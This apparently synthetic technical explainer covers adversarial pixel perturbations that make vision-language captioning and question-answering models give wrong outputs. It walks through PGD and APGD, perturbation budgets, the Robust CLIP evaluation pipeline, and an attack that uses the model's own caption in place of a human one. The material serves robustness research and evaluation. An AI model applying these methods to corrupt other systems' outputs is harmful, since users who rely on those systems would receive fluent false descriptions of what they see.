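# Non-targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning and visual question answering models without ground-truth captions

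## How captioning and question-answering models are attacked through the image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. Two common uses are image captioning, in which the model describes a picture in a sentence, and visual question answering (VQA), in which it answers a question about the picture. An attacker can make the model give a wrong caption or answer by changing the picture's pixel values by amounts that most viewers would not notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the search for one an adversarial attack. A non-targeted attack, which many papers call "untargeted", succeeds when the output becomes wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model produces an output, or describes an image, that the attacker chose beforehand.

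### From image to caption and answer

Most current models share the layout described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors. An adapter maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then reads the mapped vectors along with the text and writes the reply. "Projector" is the more common name for the adapter, and *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms. In many models the adapter is a single linear map.

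*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The image enters at 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder, which has about 417 million parameters, divides it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a feature vector for each of the 4,096 squares. Averaging over neighbouring squares reduces the 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16, and a linear map converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model expects. These vectors, called visual tokens, join the tokens of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both kinds then pass through the same layers, which *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the typical design.

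The language model now computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes how each new token depends on the visual tokens, the prompt and the text generated so far. The same 256 visual tokens might lead to "A dog lying on the grass" if the prompt asks for a description, or to "brown" if the prompt is "What colour is the dog?" The two tasks differ only in the prompt, so a disturbance in the picture reaches the language model in the same way in both.

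Some models connect their vision and language parts differently. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) attacks OpenFlamingo, whose language model receives image features through extra cross-attention layers as it generates text. This changes little for the attacker, because an unbroken chain of computation still connects the pixels to the words.

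### The probability of a fixed sentence

Writing one token at a time gives the model a probability for any whole text. If x is the image and y a text of L tokens, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where y_l is the token at position l and y_{<l} stands for all tokens before it. When there is a prompt, it stands beside x in the condition, as in the version that Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use.

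The formula also applies to sentences that the model did not write. To score a fixed sentence, one feeds it in token by token and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. Suppose the four probabilities for "A dog on grass" are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented figures). Their product is 0.06. Products of many probabilities become unmanageably small, so in practice one adds up their negative logarithms instead, which here gives about 2.81. This sum is called the negative log-likelihood, or the loss. It is low when the model assigns the sentence a high probability given the picture, and high when the probability is low. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, already scored captions this way on an older generation of captioning models.

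Every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable, so an attacker who has full access to the model can compute the rate at which increasing each pixel value on its own would raise or lower the loss of the chosen sentence. Together, these rates form the gradient. The attacks described below mostly differ in which quantity they take the gradient of.

### How much the image may change

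The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to four levels. Some papers give the budget as a decimal. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) test budgets of 0.05 to 0.20, or roughly 13/255 to 51/255, which is far more than most work on captioning allows.

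The budget is a proxy for invisibility, and how good a proxy it is depends on its size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted it as a natural way to capture perceptual similarity and added that fuller notions of similarity still needed research.

Perturbations of 1/255 are hard to see. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a picture at this budget to warn participants that a perturbation may be hard to spot. Schlarmann and Hein describe their perturbations at 1/255 and 4/255 as hardly visible, especially the smaller ones. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated the changes from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed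 below 2 for changes of one, two, four and eight levels and rose above 2.5 for sixteen.

Viewers miss more alterations when they can't compare a picture with the original. Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) labelled 50 pictures, half of them altered. They identified 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, even though they knew to look for alterations. Detection also depends on the attack method. In a second test, participants had to choose the half of the pictures that looked most altered, and they caught 84% of those altered by one older method at 16/255.

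A perturbation of 16/255 can alter the content of an image as well as add grain. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a photograph of a bobsled in which an attack of this size removed the kerb beside the track and imprinted faint shapes on the white background. This is a problem for non-targeted attacks, because a caption that omits an object the attack has visibly erased is arguably correct. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations imperceptible. Its attacked images had an average structural similarity to the clean images (1 would be identical) of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. It seems fair to treat 1/255 and 4/255 as hidden from an ordinary viewer, 8/255 as borderline, and 16/255 as visible to anyone who compares the two images.

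### One step of the search

Within the budget the attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the loss most. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), one step of which Mądry and colleagues write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The attacker runs the current image x^t through the model, computes the loss L, and takes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The model's weights, which training would update, stay fixed. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient component, because the budget limits each pixel value separately and there is no reason to move one value less than another. Each value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then clips any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

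If a pixel has a value of 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 1/255, four upward steps raise the pixel to 124. A fifth would raise it to 125, but clipping returns it to 124. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255. To lower the loss instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Zini and colleagues take 50 steps, while Schlarmann and Hein take 500 for most of their measurements and 5,000 for some. To test whether the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They used classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the finding is only suggestive for models that write sentences.

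A weakness of PGD is that the user must fix the step size in advance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed APGD, a variant that adjusts the step size during the run. APGD begins with a large step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. APGD also adds part of the previous move to the next one (momentum). The user sets only the number of iterations. On 32 of 43 defended classifiers, APGD beat the best of six hand-tuned versions of PGD with the standard loss. It is now also commonly used to attack vision-language models,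 sometimes with small changes. For example, Schlarmann and Hein start with a step of ε because they found that this made the attack stronger.

### What the attacker can open

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all of them and can backpropagate the loss through the whole model to the image's pixels. This is possible for any model whose weights are public. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the weights of only one part, almost always the vision encoder. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no weights and can at most submit images and read the replies. Black-box attackers usually alter an image to mislead a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and hope that the same image also misleads the target model. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

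The grey-box case has a practical basis. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PA-Attack* that developers often pair the same vision encoder with different language models, so access to one encoder can help an attacker against several systems. The encoder is also small. Zini and colleagues report that it holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open models, and 0.9% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that shares its encoder with a much smaller model in the same family.

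Papers use these labels inconsistently, so the gradients the attacker could compute matter more than the label. Zini and colleagues call their method white-box because they have full access to the encoder, but it is grey-box by the definitions above because they never run the language model while computing the attack. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows every weight but does not know what the user does to the image before feeding it to the model.

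### Two goals, and what counts as wrong

With the loss of a fixed sentence and a budget in hand, both goals fit on a line each. Schlarmann and Hein give them in essentially this form:

$$\text{non-targeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$$

In the non-targeted line, y is the reference text, the caption or answer that the attack pushes the model away from. In the targeted line, ŷ is the text the attacker wants the model to produce, such as "Please reset your password". The target can also be an image. Zini and colleagues try to make a model describe an image of a tank as if it showed something else, such as an ambulance.

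A targeted attacker knows exactly when to stop, but a non-targeted attacker knows this only in the older setting of image classification, where a model chooses one label from a fixed list. If the right label is "dog", any other label is an error, and the attacker can force one by lowering the score of "dog" far enough.

Free text has no fixed list of classes. Chen and colleagues observed that treating each caption as its own class would produce an enormous number of classes, many with the same meaning. In their example of a street scene, the model's three most likely captions include "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and "A stop sign on the corner of a street". An attack could make the first very unlikely and leave the model with the second, which is just as true. Raising the loss of one caption can therefore lead to a wrong description but doesn't guarantee one. Short answers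 are more like class labels, but even then "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right.

Researchers therefore judge the outcome with scores that compare the output with several human texts. For captions the usual one is CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*. It breaks the model's caption and each human caption into all their runs of one, two, three and four words. Every run receives a weight that grows with its frequency in the sentence and shrinks with the number of images in the dataset whose captions contain it, so that "bald eagle" counts for much and "on a" for almost nothing. For runs of length n, the score of a caption c against m human captions s₁ to s_m is the average cosine similarity of the weight vectors g:

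$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

CIDEr is the mean over the four lengths. A later variant, CIDEr-D, multiplies the result by ten, penalises captions whose length differs from the human ones and limits the credit for repeated phrases. On the scale used in attack papers, 0 is the worst score and scores can exceed 100. Schlarmann and Hein give two reference points on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs: the best model of 2023 scored 155.1, and human captions shuffled onto the wrong images scored about 3.

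VQA accuracy, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced together with their dataset, is simpler. Ten people answer each question, and the model's answer earns

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{matches}}{3},\, 1\right)$$

where "matches" is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, once capital letters, punctuation and articles are out of the way. An answer that two people gave earns 0.67; three or more earn full marks. Exact matching is workable because 89.32% of the answers in the dataset are a single word, although, as *Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes, "yes" and "no" can both earn full marks on the same question.

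Both scores depend on text that people wrote, and so does the non-targeted objective if y is a human caption or answer. A benchmark dataset supplies this text, but a new photograph from someone's phone has no caption and no list of ten answers. The attacker can still compute gradients and keep to the budget, but needs something else to use as y, the text the attack pushes the model away from.

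## The standard attack, which needs a ground-truth caption

The simplest choice for y is a ground-truth caption or answer, meaning one that a person wrote for the image. Schlarmann and Hein made this choice in 2023, and evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still build on their attack.

### The 2023 attack on OpenFlamingo

Their model, OpenFlamingo-9B, joins the vision encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to a language model of seven billion parameters. Its prompt can include a few example images with captions, placed before the image that the model has to describe. An attacker might be able to alter these as well, so the full objective has more terms than the general version above:

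$$\max_{\delta_q,\,\delta_c} \; -\log p(y \mid q+\delta_q,\, c+\delta_c,\, z)$$

Here q is the image to describe, c is the set of example images, z is the text that accompanies them, and y is the ground-truth text. The perturbations δ_q and δ_c have separate budgets, ε_q and ε_c. If the attacker can alter only q, ε_c is zero. If the prompt has no example images (the "zero-shot" setting), c is omitted.

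The formula does not specify which human text to use. For COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, Schlarmann and Hein used one of the captions supplied with each image. For two question-answering datasets, OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz (questions from blind people), they sampled one of the human answers. Each VizWiz image has ten answers, and often one is "unanswerable" while others are accurate, so they excluded "unanswerable" from the sampling unless it made up more than half of the ten. Without this rule, some runs would have pushed the model away from "unanswerable" while it was giving a good answer, and the objective would not have pushed it away from that answer.

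They ran 500 steps of APGD on 1,000 samples from each dataset. The zero-shot results were:

| Dataset | Score | Clean images | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k | CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | VQA accuracy | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | VQA accuracy | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

At 4/255, the COCO score is lower than the score of about 3 for human captions shuffled onto the wrong images. Shuffled captions presumably score above zero because many COCO captions share stock phrases. The captions were already plainly wrong at 1/255. The model captioned a photograph of grazing horses "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket" and one of a toilet covered in graffiti "Two men cleaning an underwater oil spill".

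Example images gave the model little protection. Four of them raised its clean COCO score to 94.56, but at 1/255 the score still fell to 11.30 when the attacker altered only the image to describe, and to 11.09 when the attacker altered all five images. The attack also worked with only part of the perturbation. When Schlarmann and Hein kept the largest 60% of the pixel changes and set the rest to zero, the zero-shot COCO score was still only 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255.

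These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenFlamingo is an old model and the same group published a stronger and faster attack a year later. The first version also had a weakness that was not apparent from its near-zero scores.

### One caption among many correct ones

Suppose a model can give only four captions for a photograph of a dog, with the invented probabilities in the second column. The attacker takes the first caption as the reference text and lowers its probability to 0.01. If the other three probabilities keep their proportions, each is multiplied by 0.99/0.60, or 1.65.

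| Caption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A dog lying on the grass | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| A brown dog resting on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.495 |
| A dog outside in the sun | 0.20 | 0.330 |
| A cat lying on the grass | 0.10 | 0.165 |

After the attack, the three dog captions together still have a probability of 83.5%, down from 90%, and the most likely caption is now the second one, which is just as correct as the first. The attack looks successful only if we judge it by the loss of the reference caption, which rises from 0.92 to 4.61.

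The loss can also rise because of a single unimportant word. If the probability of "A" in the earlier caption "A dog on grass" falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and the other words' probabilities stay the same, the loss rises from 2.81 to 7.42. The model might still describe the same dog, but begin with "The".

Both examples exaggerate the problem. All captions depend on the same visual tokens, so a perturbation that makes "dog" unlikely in one caption will usually make it unlikely in the others. This is probably why a single caption was enough to ruin OpenFlamingo's output. Still, the objective rewards any increase in the reference caption's loss, even one that doesn't change the output's meaning.

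Short answers have a similar problem. Suppose seven people answered "white" and three answered "tan". Under the VQA formula, both answers earn full marks. If the attacker samples "tan" but the model's answer is "white", the attack lowers the probability of an answer the model wasn't going to give. The model may still answer "white" and keep its full score.

### The Robust CLIP pipeline

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced the single attack with a sequence of faster ones that use the five human-written captions COCO and Flickr30k provide for each image. They first run 100 steps of APGD against one caption at half precision (16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit), which makes each step faster but the attack somewhat weaker. They then score the model's new caption and set the image aside if the caption's CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k. The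 remaining images are attacked again using the next human-written caption. Any image still above the cut-off after all five runs gets a final run at full 32-bit precision, against the caption that led to the lowest score and starting from the perturbation found in that run. The slower 32-bit attack is therefore used only on the images that are hardest to break.

For questions, the pipeline uses the five most frequent of the ten human answers and sets a sample aside only when its score reaches zero. Schlarmann and colleagues then add targeted runs that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". On TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the picture, they found "Maybe" was enough. Targeted runs suit this non-targeted evaluation because few people answer a question about a picture with "Maybe", so a model that gives this answer almost certainly scores zero, whereas a model pushed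 away from "white" may settle on "off-white".

The new pipeline reduced the scores of undefended models to nearly zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that combines the same CLIP encoder with another language model, fell from a CIDEr of 115.5 on COCO to 4.0 at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering dataset, fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

Two groups have compared an attack on one text with an attack on several. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the 2023 attack and their own on OpenFlamingo, using 200 samples per dataset. Malik and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaVA in 2026, using 500 images per dataset and a perturbation limit of 8/255. In the table, "robust" means an encoder trained to resist perturbations. COCO figures are CIDEr scores, and VQAv2 figures are accuracy.

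| Model and budget | Encoder | Dataset | One text | Several texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B, 2/255 | standard | COCO | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, 2/255 | robust | COCO | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, 2/255 | standard | VQAv2 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, 2/255 | robust | VQAv2 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8/255 | standard | COCO | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8/255 | robust | COCO | 48.55 | 17.91 |
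| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8/255 | standard | VQAv2 | 26.34 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8/255 | robust | VQAv2 | 35.72 | 19.12 |

The choice of attack hardly matters for captions from a standard encoder, because either attack brings the score close to zero, but it matters a great deal with a robust encoder. The robust OpenFlamingo scored more than twice as high under the one-text attack as under the stronger one, so using only the one-text attack would have overstated its robustness. The stronger attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes.

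It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the extra texts. In the OpenFlamingo comparison, the one-text attack already ran at single precision, so higher precision can't explain the difference. The extra texts are the most likely cause for captions, but the VQAv2 results also include the benefit of the targeted runs. In the LLaVA comparison, the one-text attack ran at half precision and the stronger one ended at single precision, so the effect of the extra texts can't be separated from that of precision.

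The LLaVA results contain another hint that the reference text was the bottleneck. With a standard encoder and one answer as the reference, Malik and colleagues measured a VQAv2 accuracy of 28.40% at 4/255 and 26.34% at 8/255, so doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by only about two points. On TextVQA, accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 6.52%. With several answers as references, accuracy on both datasets fell to zero at 8/255. We would expect this pattern if the single-answer attack often pushed the model away from an answer that didn't matter.

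Evaluations still follow this recipe. In *AdPO*, a proposal for training more robust encoders, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of APGD against ground-truth captions and dropped samples once their score fell below a threshold. The stronger of Malik and colleagues' two settings uses the same pipeline, with several texts, early stopping and a final run at single precision. When they retested the AdPO encoder with this setting, they found its robustness about as limited as that of the robust encoder from 2024.

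### What the human texts cost

Schlarmann and Hein consider a third-party attacker who posts altered images online to harm the people who later show them to a model. If a photograph has no caption, the attacker can write one in a few seconds, but doing this for thousands of images is a real obstacle. Visual question answering is a bigger problem, because an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can't write the answer in advance.

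Defenders face the same difficulty when they generate attacks for training, because they need fresh adversarial images for a large dataset and many image datasets have no captions. Liu and colleagues trained on ImageNet, whose images have only class labels. They used a non-targeted attack on the encoder's features, partly because it doesn't depend on labelled data. They used human captions only to test the finished model.

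The 2024 pipeline uses the five human captions of each image as reference texts. It also uses them to determine when an image counts as broken, which run to repeat at higher precision, and what the final score is. The evaluator therefore chooses attacks by the same measure that the evaluation reports, which raises a question about the scores.

Selecting by score is a sensible way to test a model's robustness, because the aim is to find the worst result within the budget. The score is less suitable for estimating how often a user would receive a false description. CIDEr rewards shared wording, so "A canine rests upon a lawn" would score close to zero against five captions that mention a dog on the grass. Selecting for low CIDEr therefore favors changes of wording as much as changes of meaning.

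For undefended models this makes little difference, because a caption about a giraffe at a bucket is wrong by any standard. It could matter for intermediate scores. When the robust LLaVA falls from 48.55 to 17.91, some of the lost points may reflect unusual phrasing. One remedy would be to attack with some of the five captions and score with the others, but Schlarmann and colleagues use all five for both.

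### Whether non-targeted successes can be counted

An attack that needs no human caption is older than all of this. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, studied captioning models of an earlier design, in which a convolutional network reads the image and a recurrent network writes the sentence. Most of their paper is about targeted attacks that force chosen words into chosen positions. Near the end they also give a non-targeted version, which in the notation used here is

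$$\min_{\delta} \; \log p(y_0 \mid x+\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2^2$$

where y₀ is the caption that the model itself wrote for the clean image. The first term pushes the model away from that caption. The second takes the place of a fixed budget by penalising large perturbations, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Xu and colleagues showed two results of this attack, and in both the model produced an ungrammatical string of words. They explained that an attack on a classifier moves its prediction from one valid label to another, whereas a meaningful caption is surrounded by a huge number of meaningless word sequences, and a model pushed away from it will probably land on one of those. They concluded that "it makes no sense to calculate how many captions are fooled" by such attacks. They did think the attack provided evidence that captioning models hadn't learned grammar very well.

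The prediction about grammar doesn't hold for newer models, at least at small budgets. The eight captions that Schlarmann and Hein printed for 1/255, which they say they did not hand-pick, are readable English, though one or two break off early. At 4/255, one output does repeat "spider web" over and over. LLaVA's captions also stay readable under attack. Liu and colleagues show it describing a tray with a sandwich and fries as "A man riding a skateboard down a ramp". In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attack at 2/255 changes the caption from a crane lifting concrete to a man in camouflage on a lawn mower. A fluent false caption is more dangerous to the user than gibberish, because gibberish is easier to recognize as an error.

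A caption can change completely and remain true, as in the dog example, so counting changed captions would overstate the damage. Gibberish outputs are a weaker objection to such a count, because they are still failures of the model. Most later work instead measures how far the outputs have drifted from captions written by people. *VEAttack* (2025) reports five caption scores, including CIDEr and BLEU@4. BLEU@4, an older measure based on matching runs of up to four words, fell by 86.7% on COCO. Mei and colleagues average the percentage drop in score across several tasks. *VALD* (2026), which concerns a defence, compares sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning that should give a paraphrase more credit than word overlap does. It states that it takes its test images from COCO and Flickr8k because human captions are available there. All these evaluations need human captions for scoring,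 even when the attack itself does not use them.

Researchers have also gone back to counting successful attacks. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* uses GPT-4 to classify each attacked output as completely successful, "fooled-only" or failed. The attack is targeted, and the name "fooled-only" suggests outputs that no longer fit the image but don't match the target either. Such outputs are non-targeted successes. The clean images in that experiment came from ImageNet, so they had no human captions to compare with.

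## Using the model's own output in place of a human caption

Xu and colleagues used the captioning model's own output as their reference text. This choice does not depend on the older design of the models they studied, because any model that can describe a picture can supply the text that the attack pushes it away from. An attack with this own-output reference needs only a picture, a prompt and the model's weights. It uses the same loss, gradient and budget as the standard attack.

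### The procedure

1. Give the model the clean image x and a prompt, such as "Describe the image in one sentence", and keep the reply y₀.
2. Freeze y₀, so that it remains the reference text while the image changes.
3. Use PGD or APGD to find the perturbation within the budget that makes y₀ least likely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p(y_0 \mid x+\delta)$$

4. Give the model the altered image and the same prompt, let it write a new reply, and compare that reply with y₀ or with the picture.

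The model generates text only in the first and last steps. During the search it only scores y₀, so each search step takes the same amount of compute as with a human caption.

Both replies should come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If the model samples at random, two replies to the same clean image can differ, and the comparison in step 4 will pick up changes that the attack didn't cause. *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding throughout and the same length settings for clean and attacked images.

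Recent models also tend to open with a stock phrase. Several of the clean descriptions that He and colleagues print begin "This image shows" or "The image shows". The attacker can leave these words out of the sum so that the loss reflects the content of the description.

For step 4, Zini and colleagues use a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, as an LLM judge. It compares the tested model's descriptions of the clean and altered images, and the attack counts as a success if they differ in content. Their attack works on the vision encoder alone, but the same test would work equally well for an attack that uses the model's own output as its reference. Neither that attack nor its score would need any human text.

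The reference depends on the prompt. A caption gives the attacker an output to steer the model away from when the user asks for a description, but the user may ask about the number plate instead. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), which proposes an attack on the encoder's visual tokens, reports that encoder attacks transferred between tasks in a way that an end-to-end attack, computed through the whole model, did not.

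### What the change of reference does to the gradient

A small example shows how the two kinds of reference differ. Suppose the model has written "A" and is about to choose the next word, with probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "puppy" and 0.1 for "cat" (invented figures, with all other words ignored). The network first computes an unbounded score for each word, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

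$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The gradient of the loss −log p_k with respect to these logits is p_k − 1 for the reference word k and p_j for every other word j. If the reference word is "dog", the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The attack backpropagates this gradient to the pixels and changes them to lower the logit of "dog" and raise the other two, as far as the budget permits.

Suppose a human annotator wrote "A puppy on the grass". The gradient at the same position is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), so the attack lowers "puppy" and raises "dog", the word the model would have produced anyway. The sampled answer "tan" in the previous section has the same problem on a larger scale. A greedy own-output reference avoids it at the start of the attack because each of its words was the model's most probable word at that position. Shared visual tokens make the problem milder in practice, as they do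 for whole captions.

Words the model is confident about are harder to attack in this way. If "dog" has a probability of 0.99, its entry in the gradient is only −0.01, so the first steps act mainly on words the model was less sure about. The entry grows as the word becomes less likely, reaching −0.999 at a probability of 0.001, even though the model has already switched to another word by then. Because the likelihood loss has no upper limit, part of the attack's effort can go into further suppressing words the model no longer outputs.

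The model's own output, used as the reference, is still only one of many correct captions. In the earlier table of four captions, the reference was also the model's most likely output, and after the attack the model produced another true caption.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define end-to-end attacks as those that increase the discrepancy between a model's outputs on the clean and altered images. They describe Schlarmann and Hein's attack this way, although the original uses a ground-truth caption. To compare it with their own method, they ran their version of the attack on BLIP-2, an open captioning model. At a budget of 8/255, the attack took 28.4 seconds per image, and a judge model rated 84.4% of BLIP-2's captions as no longer fitting the Flickr30k pictures.

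If the code matched the description, the own-output attack had a success rate of 84.4% with full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the run with human captions, so the figure can't be used to tell which reference is stronger. It suggests, though, that the attack works without a ground-truth caption.

### The precedent in image classification

Attacks on image classifiers involve the same choice between a human label and the model's own prediction. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet classifiers on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step against the true label. The trained classifiers scored higher on the attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. They attributed it to the single step changing the image so simply and predictably that the network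 can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advises against one-step attacks that use the true label. One alternative is to use the model's predicted label, the classification counterpart of y₀. Label leaking matters to a defender who trains on the attacked images, but it matters little to someone who only wants to test a finished model.

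Replacing the true label with a classifier's own prediction changes the attack only on images the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise the two labels are the same. But a captioning model's output almost never matches the human caption word for word, even when both are correct, so using it as the reference changes the attack on nearly every image.

### Several outputs, and outputs from later in the attack

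To deal with paraphrases, the attacker can let the model write K captions of the clean image with random sampling and push it away from all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p(y^{(k)} \mid x+\delta)$$

Schlarmann and colleagues' gain from using five human captions suggests that using several captions from the model could also help. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because five people probably vary their wording more than one model does.

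Averaging has an unexpected cost, however. If the attacker samples many times in the example above, about 60% of the samples will have "dog" in the second position, 30% "puppy" and 10% "cat". The average gradient is then

$$0.6\,(-0.4,\,0.3,\,0.1) + 0.3\,(0.6,\,-0.7,\,0.1) + 0.1\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,-0.9) = (0,\,0,\,0)$$

The three pushes cancel because lowering every word in proportion to its probability leaves no word to gain probability. With five samples they cancel only partly, and the first step follows whatever imbalance the sampling produced by chance. The attacker can avoid the problem by attacking one sampled caption at a time and keeping the best result, as the Robust CLIP pipeline does with human captions.

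A second variant updates the reference during the attack. After a number of steps, the attacker has the model caption the partly altered image and uses this caption as the new reference. This helps if the model has only switched from "A dog lying on the grass" to "A brown dog resting on a lawn", because the attack then works against the caption the model would now give.

Refreshing the reference after the attack has succeeded can undo it. If the model writes the false caption "A cat lying on the grass", making that caption the new reference pushes the model away from it and possibly back to a true one. A safer version keeps the clean caption among the references and stores the best image found so far. The attacker can also have an LLM judge compare each new caption with the clean one, and refresh the reference only while the two agree.

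He and colleagues refresh only the positions in the caption where their attack acts. Every 50 steps, out of 300 in total, the attack selects these positions again from the caption that the altered image currently produces. Their loss has no reference text to push away from, so it can't send the model back toward the truth in the way just described.

### A caption written by another model

The attacker may also take the reference caption from a different captioning model, for instance when the attack runs on a vision encoder that cannot generate text. Zhang and colleagues normally ask GPT-4o for a short description of each image. To test how much the choice of captioner matters, they switched to the much smaller BLIP-2, and the success rate on LLaVA went from 55.4% to 55.3%.

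The success rate is based on a judge that checks whether LLaVA's new caption is a plausible description of the clean image, even if it leaves things out. The judge never compares the caption with the GPT-4o or BLIP-2 text, so the score's design does not favour either reference. A second score, the similarity that CLIP models assign to the clean image and the new caption, was 0.2978 with GPT-4o and 0.2979 with BLIP-2. It was 0.3151 for LLaVA's captions of unaltered images, so the difference between captioners is much smaller than the effect of the attack.

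The caption contributes a good deal to the attack even though the captioner made no difference, so a rough caption is enough. In another experiment in the paper, a loss that only moved the image's features away from their clean values had a success rate of 39.0% on LLaVA. The rate rose to 44.2% when the attack also pushed the image's features away from those of the caption, to 48.8% when it targeted the image regions matching the caption's noun phrases, and to 55.4% when it used the caption to decide where to concentrate the perturbation.

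This result doesn't carry over directly to the likelihood loss, which depends on the caption's exact words. Zhang and colleagues use the caption to find the dog and move the image away from the idea of a dog, so "a dog on grass" works as well as "a brown puppy resting outdoors". With the likelihood loss, another model's caption has the same weakness as a human one, because it may contain words the attacked model would never have written. Zhang and colleagues also expect captions that miss or distort the main objects to substantially weaken their attack, but both captioners in this test were competent, so it didn't measure that case.

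### Using the whole set of probabilities

A loss computed against a reference text uses only the probability of the reference word at each position. Two other losses use the probabilities of all words in the vocabulary. Both still need the clean caption y₀, because the model predicts each word from the words before it.

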